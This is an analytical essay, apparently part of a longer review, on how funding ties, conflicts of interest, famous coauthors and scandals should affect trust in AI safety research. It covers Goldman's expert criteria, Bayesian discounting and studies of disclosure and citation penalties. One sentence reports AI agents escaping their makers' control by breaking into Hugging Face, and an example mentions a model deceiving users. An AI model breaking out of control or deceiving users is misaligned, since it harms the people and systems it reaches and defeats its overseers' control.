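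Most research papers contain both argument and testimony. Readers can assess the argument themselves, but they take the authors' word that the experiments were run as described and that nothing important was left out. In Aikin's example, young adults carrying book bags on a campus are probably students, until we learn that they are also wearing visitor badges. Similarly, a paper might report three tests in which a model deceived its users and omit forty in which it did not. Readers would be misled even if the paper's reasoning were faultless. Ties are therefore more relevant to how authors chose their evidence than to whether that evidence supports the conclusion.

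People also have good reason to look into someone's background before giving them power. When NIST staff objected to Paul Christiano's appointment, they were worried about decisions he had not yet made, and nobody can check the reasoning for such decisions in advance. The same objection would have been a poor reply to one of his papers, because readers can check a paper's reasoning themselves.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

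Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a layperson can do when two experts disagree and the layperson knows too little to judge the dispute directly. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
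- their interests and biases
- their track records

A layperson can learn something from a debate between experts even without following the arguments. If one expert answers every point her rival raises, and the rival never answers hers, she probably knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, polished manner is a much weaker sign, since people can learn it.

His rule on interests is that a layperson should trust the unbiased expert if there is excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and nothing else to go on. Disputes about AI safety rarely meet those conditions. A company's researcher may own shares in it, while a researcher who criticises the company may depend on a donor with strong views about AI. The layperson then has to compare two biases, and the rule includes no method for doing that.

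Goldman worries more about a bias that most of a field shares. Researchers who compete with other fields for money might habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the experts who could confirm a finding or vouch for its author would have the same bias. AI safety researchers could be suspected of this, since many of them rely on a few funders and took up the subject because they were already worried. That suspicion is not evidence that they overstate their results.

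Track records may be a layperson's best guide. Only a specialist can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right evidently knows something that other people don't. A few predictions in AI safety have become checkable in this way. Years ago, outsiders could not assess the prediction that AI agents would escape from their makers' control, but they could after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A fair record would also include failed predictions, which people are less keen to mention. It could never include a confirmation of the most disputed prediction, that AI will wipe out humanity, because nobody would be alive to confirm it.

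Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can judge well between experts, and *No Trespassing!* argues for abandoning Goldman's problem altogether. But readers of AI safety research have to judge claims before philosophers agree, and knowing about a funding or coauthorship tie can be of some use to them even if they never find out which expert is right.

### How much to discount

Hahn, Harris and Corner observe in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional theories of argument offer little guidance on how far a source's unreliability should weaken a claim. Probability theory can supply an answer. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, proposed that many so-called fallacies are types of argument that can be strong or weak depending on their content. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can measure that strength.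 The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that 20 percent of new AI models are dangerous. A neutral evaluator reports danger for 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. Another evaluator is more inclined to report danger, perhaps because its donors expect bad news. It reports danger for 90 percent of the dangerous models and 45 percent of the safe ones.

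Of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The neutral evaluator flags 160 of the dangerous models and 80 of the safe ones, so two thirds of its flags are correct. The other evaluator flags 180 dangerous models and 360 safe ones, so only a third of its flags are correct.

| | Neutral evaluator | Evaluator inclined to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 8 | 2 |
| Chance of danger before any report | 20% | 20% |
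| Chance of danger after an alarm | 67% | 33% |
| Chance of danger after a "safe" verdict | 5% | 4% |

An evaluator's tendency to raise alarms makes an alarm much weaker evidence, but not worthless. It should still make a reader more worried, because it raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 20 percent to 33 percent. The alarm would be a sign that the model is safe only if the evaluator were more likely to raise it about a safe model than about a dangerous one. That could be true of a practised liar, but a grant from a worried donor is nowhere near enough to show it.

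The alarm-inclined evaluator's "safe" verdicts are slightly more convincing than the neutral evaluator's, because it looks so hard for danger that it misses only 10 percent of the dangerous models. For this reason, a report that goes against its author's interest often deserves extra weight. But that depends on how the bias affects the verdicts. If the evaluator took the neutral evaluator's results and changed half of the "safe" verdicts to alarms at random, the remaining "safe" verdicts would be only as convincing as the neutral evaluator's.

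The same reasoning applies to companies. An evaluator that wants to please an AI company might report danger for only 40 percent of dangerous models and 2 percent of safe ones. If a model had a 20 percent chance of being dangerous before the evaluation, a "safe" verdict would lower that chance only to 13 percent, while a "dangerous" verdict would raise it to 83 percent. Similarly, when Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, criticised OpenAI's treatment of its critics, his criticism carried weight because he had more to lose by making it than a competitor would have had.

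Readers can't discount a claim because of a researcher's tie without knowing which way the tie would bias the researcher. A critic who alleges both that EA money makes researchers exaggerate the danger of AI models and that it makes them go easy on Anthropic's models can dismiss any finding by choosing whichever allegation fits.

A source's reliability also matters less when people have other evidence. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, compare advice to invest in a company with advice to give up smoking. Someone who starts out 50 percent sure that the investment is good becomes 99.5 percent sure after hearing from an adviser they trust, but should drop to 75 percent on learning that the adviser has an even chance of being unreliable. Someone who was already 80 percent sure that they should stop smoking drops only from 99.9 percent to 92 percent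 on learning the same about their doctor.

Readers of a safety report can get other evidence by checking the work or waiting for someone else to check it. After one alarm, the probability of danger is 67 percent if the evaluator is neutral and 33 percent if the evaluator is inclined to raise alarms. If a second, neutral team repeats the test independently and also finds danger, the probabilities rise to 94 and 80 percent. After another such confirmation they are 99 and 97 percent, and it hardly matters who ran the first test.

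People seem to reason roughly this way, at least about short invented examples. *Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) reports three experiments on the argument that something must be bad because Hitler did it. Participants found the argument about as convincing as it should be according to Bayes' theorem. In Oaksford and Hahn's experiment, 32 psychology students read dialogues in which one speaker attacked the source of a claim, for example by saying that a man who recommended Ford cars knew nothing about cars. On average, the attacks lowered belief in the claims from 50 to 37 percent.

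Rejecting a claim because Hitler held it is an extreme case of guilt by association. On the Bayesian account, membership of a group counts against a person's claim if the group's members are wrong about that subject more often than other people with similar knowledge. The people who mapped ties within effective altruism counted grants, jobs and friendships, but they would have needed to count mistakes to show that the movement's members are unreliable about AI.

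The weakness of this approach is that the numbers in examples like these are made up. Working out how often a real evaluator raises false alarms requires knowing which models were safe, and for the most serious dangers, that is what people disagree about. So the arithmetic is more reliable for the direction of a discount than for its size.

### When ten reports count for fewer than ten

Agreement between experts is persuasive because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Three neutral evaluators who worked independently and all reported danger would raise the probability from 20 percent to 99. Goldman shows that this depends entirely on their independence. For two reports, A and B, the combined likelihood ratio is:

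[P(A if dangerous) ÷ P(A if safe)] × [P(B if dangerous, given A) ÷ P(B if safe, given A)]

If B's author repeats whatever A contains, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and B adds no evidence. B also adds no evidence if its author repeats A only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, as long as they are just as likely to repeat it when it is wrong as when it is right.

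Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general. One possible exception is a follower who chose a leader carefully. Goldman's calculation assumes that the leader's reliability is known, but people often have to guess at it, and a good judge's decision to trust a leader is a reason to think the leader is more reliable. This reason is strongest when the follower has a record of choosing well, and weak when a crowd of followers all chose the leader because their friends had.

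A shared funder usually makes reports partly dependent, even if nobody copies anyone. It may have picked people who already agreed with each other, or its grantees may use the same tests and ask the same colleagues for comments. Even a small chance of shared influence can make agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that some shared influence leads all the evaluators to report danger whatever the facts, and that otherwise they are neutral and independent. Three alarms then raise the probability that a model is dangerous to 72 percent instead of 99. Ten alarms out of ten raise it only to 43 percent, which is less than a single alarm would. Independent evaluators who each miss a fifth of the dangerous models would rarely all catch the same one, so perfect agreement among ten suggests the shared influence.

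Shared funding is a serious problem for AI safety, where most of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient. Ten papers by Coefficient's grantees that reach the same conclusion are probably weaker evidence than ten by unconnected researchers, but they could still be much stronger evidence than one. In Goldman's account, a second expert adds evidence if they reached the conclusion independently, or if they examined the first expert's reasons critically and could have rejected them. Ten teams with the same donor that run different experiments on different models and publish all their data might therefore provide more independent evidence than two teams with different donors that both rely on one flawed test.

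Critics of AI safety can also seem to agree independently when one is repeating another. A reader who came across Kevin Bass, DataRepublican and Freedom Bunker might think three investigators had reached the same conclusion, but Freedom Bunker was repeating what Bass had said.

### A test for an alleged tie

A reader who comes across an accusation of this kind can ask six questions about it.

1. **Is the tie real, and did it exist at the right time?** Longview's FTX money is a poor reason to doubt Page Hedley, who arrived there after FTX collapsed.
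2. **Which way would it push this particular claim?** If the accuser can't say, there is nothing to discount yet.
3. **Does the claim go that way?** If it goes the other way, the tie is no reason to trust it less and may be a reason to trust it more.
4. **How much depends on the person's word?** A tie matters a great deal for a private test of an unreleased model, and very little for a proof or for an experiment that unconnected teams have repeated.
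5. **Who else agrees, and could they have found otherwise?** Separate data and methods are better evidence of independence than separate names.
6. **Would the same tie count against someone on the reader's own side?** Aikin warns that people tend to find personal attacks relevant when the target is an opponent and irrelevant when it is an ally.

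## How much does learning who funded a study change readers' trust?

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for how much a funding tie should lower trust, but readers may lower theirs by much more or much less. Most experiments on how readers respond come from medicine, where drug companies pay for many of the trials that doctors rely on.

### Doctors and drug trials

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) asked 269 internists (specialists in adult medicine) to judge trials of three invented drugs. Each doctor read three abstracts. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was, for example whether it was blinded and how many patients dropped out. They also varied whether the abstract named no funder, a large drug company, or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research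 agency.

According to the medical news site MDedge, the odds that the doctors would prescribe a drug were 36 percent lower if its trial was weak rather than middling. Naming a drug company as the funder had nearly as large an effect, lowering the odds by 32 percent compared with naming no funder. Compared with naming the NIH, it roughly halved the doctors' willingness to prescribe.

The doctors discounted strong and weak trials alike. This worried the researchers, who said that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure", should be a primary determinant of its credibility (quoted by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) took the doctors' side. A large blinded trial gives a sponsor less room to sway the result, so the discount ought to shrink as rigour rises. But it shouldn't vanish, because readers can't tell from an abstract which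 other trials the sponsor decided not to publish.

Two other trials found no clear drop in trust. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate a single abstract about an invented antipsychotic. Those who saw that a drug company had paid for the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, and those who saw no funder rated it at 4.76. Chance could easily explain the gap, and the data rule out a drop of more than about half a point. Yet the same psychiatrists agreed strongly, at 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results.

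Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, tested the effect of disclosure on 354 French general practitioners, using disguised versions of 75 real abstracts from industry-funded trials. Disclosing both the funder and the authors' conflicts of interest lowered confidence by 0.4 points out of 10, with a margin of error from a 1.3-point fall to a 0.4-point rise. The study had enough doctors to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate one.

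The most likely reason the results disagree is that the doctors paid different amounts of attention to funding. The doctors in Kesselheim's study knew it was about funding, and they read several abstracts. The Dutch and French doctors didn't know the aim, and they read one abstract with a line about funding at the bottom. Doctors probably do trust industry-funded research less when they think about the funding, but a routine disclosure often doesn't make them think about it.

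A public accusation is much harder to overlook. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 students and then 199 other adults a series of unfamiliar scientific claims, some followed by one sentence of criticism. One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some readers then read that the research had no control group, while others read that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years.

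A conflict of interest lowered readers' opinion of the claims about as much as a flaw in the research did. Among students, the conflict lowered it by 0.41 standard deviations and the flaw by 0.44. Among the other adults, the figures were 0.58 and 0.39, a difference that could be due to chance. Calling the scientist sloppy had no clear effect in either group. The claims were chosen so that nobody would have firm views about them, and people who already know something about a subject might be harder to sway. Still, if their audience reacts like this, critics have little need to look for mistakes in research when they can point to a conflict of interest.

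### Does a respectable partner restore trust?

*Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested whether adding better-regarded partners makes a study seem fairer. In online experiments with 526 and 627 American adults, participants read about a planned study of either trans fats or genetically modified (GM) grain. Its partners were some combination of Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit. Participants rated how fair they expected the research to be on a seven-point scale, considering, for instance, whether the partners would hide unwelcome findings.

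| Partners | Trans fats study | GM grain study |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's and the nonprofit | 4.18 | 4.01 |
| Kellogg's and Purdue | 4.23 | 4.20 |
| Kellogg's, Purdue and the nonprofit | 4.82 | 4.58 |
| Purdue alone | 5.17 | 5.05 |
| The nonprofit alone | 5.42 | 5.12 |
| Purdue and the nonprofit | 5.48 | 5.32 |

Each average comes from only 26 to 50 people, so small gaps between rows mean little. Across all 15 combinations, including Kellogg's cut the fairness rating by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Including the nonprofit raised it by 0.41 and 0.27, less than half of the drop from Kellogg's. Including Purdue or the government agency made no statistically significant difference. A nonprofit partner therefore restores some trust, and a university may restore a little, but neither fully offsets the effect of including the company.

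People seem to trust an intermediary more than the company that funds it, at least until they learn about the funding. *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* (2024) reports a 2020 survey of 1,580 British adults, each of whom was shown a description of one organisation. The average trust score was 5.79 for Cancer Research UK, a charity, and 4.66 for the tobacco company Philip Morris International. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris was funding at the time, scored 5.04 among people who did not yet know about the funding. When they were told, their trust in the honesty of the foundation's scientists and in their findings fell, but their trust in the scientists' competence did not. They rated the foundation before and after the disclosure, only minutes apart, so some may have changed their answers because they thought they were expected to.

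There does not seem to be a meta-analysis of such experiments. The closest is a review by Iordanou, Antoniou and De Vos (2026), in *Public Trust in Science*, which describes 124 studies without combining their results. In the studies it covers, people trust scientists at public universities more than those at private companies but rate them equally expert. The British participants likewise doubted the scientists' motives but not their ability.

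### Which ties cost the most trust?

The widest comparison of ties comes from economics. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed 1,500 US adults and two groups of academic economists, one of them drawn from the top of the profession. Participants read a finding, rated how far they believed it, and then learned of a tie and reported how it changed their trust. These are averages across all three groups:

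| What participants learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data can review the results before release | −52% |
| The author is seeking a seat on a company board | −42% |
| The author took consulting fees from an interested company | −40% |
| The author took a research grant from an interested company | −34% |
| The author belongs to a political party and donates to it | −17% |
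| The finding agrees with a book the author wrote earlier | −12% |
| The company that supplied the data gave up its right of review | +12% |

The order of these ties is more reliable than the percentages, because participants chose from phrases that the researchers then converted to numbers. "Somewhat" less trust became 20 percent less, and "seriously" less became 50 percent less. The participants also knew that the survey was about conflicts of interest, as did the doctors in Kesselheim's study.

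A $10,000 consulting fee lowered trust by 37 percent, and a $1 million fee lowered it only somewhat more, by 44 percent. Company control over publication lowered trust more than either fee. A researcher who takes company data or money could therefore gain more trust by getting the company to waive its right of review than by accepting a smaller fee.

Economists paid some attention to whether a finding agreed with the author's earlier position. Learning that an author had written a book in favour of higher taxes made them trust her finding slightly more when it was that higher taxes did not help growth, and slightly less when it was that they did. Members of the public cut their trust by 19 percent in both cases, apparently counting the book against her whatever she found.

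Economists also lost less trust in papers from their own field. Economists who study competition cut their trust in a paper on supermarket mergers by 23 percent when they learned that its author had earned $400,000 as a company's expert witness, while financial economists cut theirs by 39 percent. When the paper was about a trading strategy and its author had taken $1 million in consulting fees, financial economists cut their trust by 15 percent and competition economists by 36 percent. Barrios and colleagues think the specialists were excusing their close colleagues. The specialists may also have known more about how such work gets done. Either way, AI safety researchers are probably not the best judges of how much their own funding should worry other people.

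A fall in trust can understate the full discount, because readers who know that conflicts are common will have allowed for them already. Let r be the fall in trust when readers learn of a conflict, and λ the share of studies that they expect to have one. Compared with a study that readers know to be free of conflicts, the full discount is:

r ÷ [1 − λ(1 − r)]

Trust fell by 28 percent on average, and Barrios and colleagues estimated that 39 percent of papers in a leading economics journal had a potential conflict. Those figures imply a full discount of 39 percent relative to a paper known to have no conflict. If readers of another field expected 90 percent of its papers to have a tie, the same full discount would produce a fall of only 6 percent when they learned of one. If readers of AI safety research barely reacted to a grant from Coefficient Giving, that could mean that they trusted the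 donor or that they had already discounted the whole field.

### When disclosure backfires

Most rules on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure, which works only if readers correct for the conflict by about the right amount and having to disclose it doesn't change what the author does. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found problems with both conditions in the laboratory. Advisers who had looked closely at a jar of coins helped other people guess its value, and some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. People who learned about this incentive still did not discount the advice enough, and advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose the incentive than when they could hide it.

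Advisers might do this for two reasons. They may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it, or they may feel that a fair warning has freed them from the duty to be accurate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms. Sunita Sah and colleagues found in 2013 that disclosure could lower listeners' trust in advice yet make them feel more pressure to take it. Listeners may feel this pressure because turning down an adviser who has just admitted a conflict can feel like accusing them.

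Later work has not settled how general these effects are. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) note that feedback, sanctions and professional norms weaken the effects in some experiments. They respond that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They also warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, though it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

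Unlike a tip about a jar of coins, a research paper takes months to produce, coauthors and reviewers read it, and readers can reject it in private without offending anyone. Naming a funder in the acknowledgements probably wouldn't lead many researchers to exaggerate, but those who know readers will discount their work have a motive to state their conclusions more strongly.

The experimenters could count the coins in the jars, so they knew that people had corrected too little. Nobody can check an invented drug trial or a forecast of AI risk this way, so we can't say whether the discounts that Kesselheim and Barrios measured were too large or too small.

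Openness may increase trust more than disclosing funding does. In a Pew Research Center survey, 57 percent of Americans said they trust findings more when the data are publicly available, and 52 percent when an independent committee has reviewed the work. Experiments described by Iordanou and colleagues also support this.

### Whom do people trust about AI?

Surveys about AI mostly ask people whom they trust, without varying who funded a study. The answers resemble those from medicine. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that respondents trusted independent scientists most and did not trust chief executives. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources Americans trusted on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five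 trusted nobody. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it had some interest in that result.

AI companies do badly in these polls, but governments may do worse. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) scored each group by taking the share of Americans who trust it to use AI responsibly and subtracting the share who distrust it. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18 and news organisations −22, while the federal government scored below −27. Only the respondents themselves, their families and their friends had positive scores. Trusting someone to use AI responsibly is different from believing what they report about its risks, so these scores are only a rough guide to how people would receive a company's safety research.

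### What the public knows about effective altruism

A tie to effective altruism can change a reader's trust only if the reader has some idea what effective altruism is, and in early 2025 very few Americans did. In Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*, a survey of about 5,600 US adults from that period, 12 percent claimed to have heard of it. After checking whether respondents could show any understanding of the term, the researchers estimated real awareness at 1 to 2 percent. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reports that in October 2023, 16 percent claimed to know the term and between 1 and 3 percent passed the checks. It found no sign of a dramatic rise in awareness since May 2022, even though FTX had collapsed in between.

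People who knew of effective altruism were divided. In *Pulse 2024*, a survey of 4,890 adults, 51 percent of those who passed the strictest awareness check viewed the movement positively and 38 percent negatively. If about 1 percent of the sample passed, as in the other surveys, these figures describe about 50 people. Among respondents who had never heard of effective altruism, 64 percent liked a description of its core ideas and 9 percent disliked it. Rethink Priorities has ties to effective altruism, which is a reason for some caution about the favourable opinions, but much less about the low awareness.

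All three surveys came before September 2026, when the Trump administration began attacking the movement by name. More people have probably heard of it since then, many of them first from its opponents.

No published experiment appears to have told readers that an effective altruist donor paid for a study and then measured their trust in it, but the other experiments allow some guesses. The name Coefficient Giving would mean little to most readers, and the effect would depend on how somebody described it. Calling it "a charitable foundation" might not lower trust at all, since Besley's participants thought better of research that involved a nonprofit. Calling it "a foundation whose main donor invested in Anthropic" would probably reduce trust somewhat if the study was about Anthropic's models, as the tobacco money did once people knew of it, although few companies have a reputation as bad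 as a tobacco company's.

Readers who know the movement well might lose less trust than they would over company money, as Barrios's participants did when they learned about an author's politics or earlier book. A funding note at the end of a paper would probably reduce trust much less than a viral post about the same grant.

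## Does a famous or disgraced coauthor change how a researcher is judged?

Readers can miss a funding note at the end of a paper, but the authors' names are at the top. A famous coauthor may lend the others some prestige, and they may share the disgrace if that coauthor later becomes notorious. Researchers have measured how readers respond to famous and disgraced coauthors, mostly in medicine and economics and often by counting citations.

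### Credit from a famous name

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions, while unknown scientists get too little for comparable ones. In his sequel, *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, he traced the idea to Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the early 1960s. One laureate had noticed that readers of a joint paper remember the name they already know, even if it is listed last. A famous coauthor may therefore attract more readers to a paper and also get most of the credit for it.

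*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how an author's name affects reviews of a real manuscript. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, wrote the manuscript with his former student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42. Of the reviewers shown only Smith's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those shown no name and 65 percent of those shown only Inoua's.

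Smith's name also attracted reviewers. According to *Pandora's Box*, the team invited 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Of those who saw Smith's name, 38.5 percent agreed, compared with 30.7 percent of those who saw no name and 28.5 percent of those who saw Inoua's. People who accept because of a laureate's name might also be kinder to the paper. To rule this out, the team randomly assigned one of the three versions to people who had agreed without seeing a name.

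It is reasonable to give a laureate some extra trust, since a reviewer can't check everything and Smith's record suggests he is careful. But the reviewers had the whole manuscript, and 42 percentage points is a large gap for a change of name to produce. The experiment used a single paper, and no reviewer saw the two names together, so we can't tell how much Smith's reputation would have helped Inoua's.

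Newcomers to computer science may face a similar disadvantage. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 leading conferences in the field and found that newcomers to a conference contributed fewer of its papers when reviewers could see the authors' names. The comparison allowed for each conference's size, age and reputation, though the conferences may have differed in other ways. The largest machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but this protects AI safety researchers less than it might, because many of their papers first appear online with names attached and some are never peer reviewed.

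### Who takes the blame for a retraction

In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) found that after scientists had a paper retracted, citations to their earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10 percent compared with the work of similar scientists. Citations fell more for eminent scientists than for others when the retraction was for fraud or other misconduct, but eminence made no clear difference after honest mistakes.

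In *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), Lu, Jin and colleagues found that after a retraction, citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9 percent a year, but that there was no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves.

*The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined how a retraction affects citations to each coauthor's earlier work. Eminent coauthors lost few citations, while less eminent ones lost substantially more, especially if they had an eminent coauthor. A junior researcher who writes with an eminent one may therefore get less of the credit if the paper succeeds and more of the blame if it fails.

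This seems to conflict with the finding that eminent scientists suffer more after fraud. One likely explanation is that readers often don't know which member of a team made a mistake. One bad paper hardly changes the record of a scientist with 200 sound ones, so readers suspect the student who has only three. But proven fraud by the eminent scientist casts doubt on the other 200 papers as well.

In a separate study, *Retractions* (2015), Azoulay and other colleagues found that papers on topics related to the retracted work also lost citations, and that they lost more when the retraction was for misconduct.

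### Collaborators who had no part in the fraud

Hussinger and Pellens (*Guilt by association*, 2019) studied people who had worked with a fraudulent scientist, but not on the fraudulent research. From 36 cases in which the US Office of Research Integrity had found misconduct, they identified 856 people who had published with the guilty scientist in the five years before the finding became public. They excluded anyone who had worked on an affected paper, and ignored every paper written with the guilty scientist. For comparison, they used 1,149 collaborators of scientists with similar grants.

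The innocent collaborators' citations fell by 8 to 9 percent relative to the comparison group. The least-cited collaborators lost the most:

| Collaborator's standing before the case | Fall in citations |
|---|---|
| Least-cited quarter | 34% |
| Second quarter | 20% |
| Third quarter | 11% |
| Most-cited quarter | No clear fall |

The figure for the third quarter is only borderline significant. Larger scandals did not do clearly more harm to collaborators than smaller ones.

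Hussinger and Pellens call this a wasteful neglect of valid research, arguing that a past collaboration has no bearing on the quality of a person's other work. They may be right, but they did not assess the quality of that work. Their main measure also compares the collaborators' papers from before and after the case. If the later papers were worse, perhaps because a laboratory had lost a key member, citations would have fallen even if nobody trusted the collaborators any less. The collaborators kept publishing as many papers as before, which is some evidence against a decline in quality. But when Hussinger and Pellens counted citations by the year they were received, only one of four versions of the analysis showed a clear drop, of 9 percent.

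No one has shown that former collaborators of fraudulent scientists make more mistakes than other people. Sometimes there is a more specific reason to doubt their work. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, gave his doctoral students data that he had invented, so investigators had to reassess many of their dissertations even though the students had done nothing wrong. The cuts at the Center for Developmental Biology in Kobe, Japan, are harder to justify. After two retractions for misconduct in 2014, the center's budget fell by 40 percent and half of its laboratories closed, merged or moved.

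Blaming every coauthor could deter fraud by making people watch their colleagues more closely. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* considers this argument and points out that the eight researchers with the most retractions had more than 320 coauthors on their problematic papers. Punishing the innocent ones would be unfair, and it might not even deter fraud. Hussinger and Pellens warn that scientists who expect to share the blame have a reason to keep quiet about a colleague's misconduct.

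### When the research is not in doubt

Sexual misconduct provides a better test of whether readers punish researchers for conduct unrelated to their findings. Widmann, Rose and Chugunova (2023), in *Allegations of Sexual Misconduct, Accused Scientists, and Their Research*, studied 212 scientists at American universities. In each case, the public allegations had some support, such as an official finding, an admission, a resignation or a settlement. The study compared citations to 10,697 articles the scientists had published before the allegations with citations to other articles from the same journal issues. Because the articles themselves did not change, a decline in their quality can't explain any loss of citations.

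Citations to articles by scientists accused of sexual misconduct fell by 5.25 percent, compared with the 6.9 to 10.8 percent that earlier studies had found after retractions. *Does the Scientific Community Sanction Sexual Misconduct?* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's announcement of the published study, describes the two penalties as similar in size, even though sexual misconduct casts no doubt on the scientists' findings. Most of the accused scientists' articles probably had several authors, so innocent coauthors lost the same citations.

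Former coauthors reacted most strongly, cutting their citations of the accused by 29 percent. Coauthors of those coauthors cut theirs by 8 percent. Researchers further away did not detectably change their behaviour, and coverage of the case in a major newspaper made no difference. In papers by former coauthors, citations of the accused fell by 39 percent when the first author was male and by 20 percent when the first author was female. Widmann and colleagues suggest that the men were trying to show that they had not been complicit. If so, some people who punish an accused scientist do so because they fear guilt by association themselves.

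The penalty was much smaller in fields where fewer than a fifth of authors were women, such as computer science, mathematics and economics. Citations there fell by only 0.8 percent, which could easily be chance. Much AI safety research is computer science, so AI safety researchers may be less likely than medical researchers to punish a colleague this way. But the estimate combines ten fields, and computer science could differ from the rest.

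Accusations of sexual misconduct may reduce a scholar's citations more than accusations of scientific misconduct. *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* (Maimone, Appel and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, compared 15 scholars accused of each. Papers by those accused of sexual misconduct lost about two citations a year relative to papers by similar scholars. Papers by those accused of scientific misconduct showed no clear loss, though with only 15 people the study could easily have missed one. Susan Feng Lu, who worked on both *The Retraction Penalty* and *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, suggested that the scholars accused of sexual misconduct may have drawn a harsher reaction because they were well known, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. She pointed out that they had been cited more than their comparison group before the accusations.

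Maimone and colleagues also surveyed 240 academics, who said they would be more willing to cite someone accused of sexual harassment than someone accused of inventing data. The citation counts suggest the opposite. People may misjudge how they would behave, or may not want to admit how they behave. Researchers' claims that they ignore a colleague's reputation are therefore weak evidence that they do.

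Hollywood provides the nearest comparison for working with someone who, unlike these scientists, was merely unpopular. Studios there blacklisted suspected communists after the Second World War. Hussinger and Pellens cite a study by Pontikes and colleagues (2010), which found that actors who had worked with somebody on the blacklist became less likely to get film parts. This was true even if they had worked together before the blacklisting, when the actors could not have known that the association would count against them.

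### Philosophers as coauthors

Well-known philosophers have written about AI with less famous researchers for years. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide audience, worked with Carl Shulman on how people should treat digital minds. Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse argued in 2022 that AI ethics should consider animals. William MacAskill wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) with Fin Moorhouse. Toby Ord has influenced the field more through his own book, *The Precipice* (2020), and *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), written with MacAskill and Krister Bykvist.

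The clearest example of borrowed prestige is David Chalmers's coauthorship of *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). Chalmers is one of the best-known living philosophers of mind and is not a leader of effective altruism. He is the last of the paper's ten authors, and Robert Long and Jeff Sebo led the work. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* argues that some AI systems have a realistic chance of being conscious or strongly agentic in the near future, and so might matter morally. It recommends that AI companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

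Anthropic has said it supported an early project on which the report was based. Kyle Fish, one of the coauthors, had joined the company to work on AI welfare by the time the report came out. When Anthropic announced its own research programme on the subject in 2025, it cited the report as the work of leading experts and named only Chalmers. This resembles what Merton's laureate described, and it shows how a company can use a famous coauthor's standing to support its own programme.

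Anthropic's support is relevant to the report's independence, but it is hard to say which way it would push the authors. A company might like people to think its models are sophisticated enough to be conscious, but might not want the obligations that would follow. Readers can check most of the report's reasoning, but they have to rely more on the authors' judgement about how likely conscious AI is. Chalmers's name adds some evidence on that question, because he had already argued in 2023 that conscious AI was a serious possibility within a decade, but the ten coauthors' opinions are not independent of one another.

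### Bostrom, MacAskill and their collaborators

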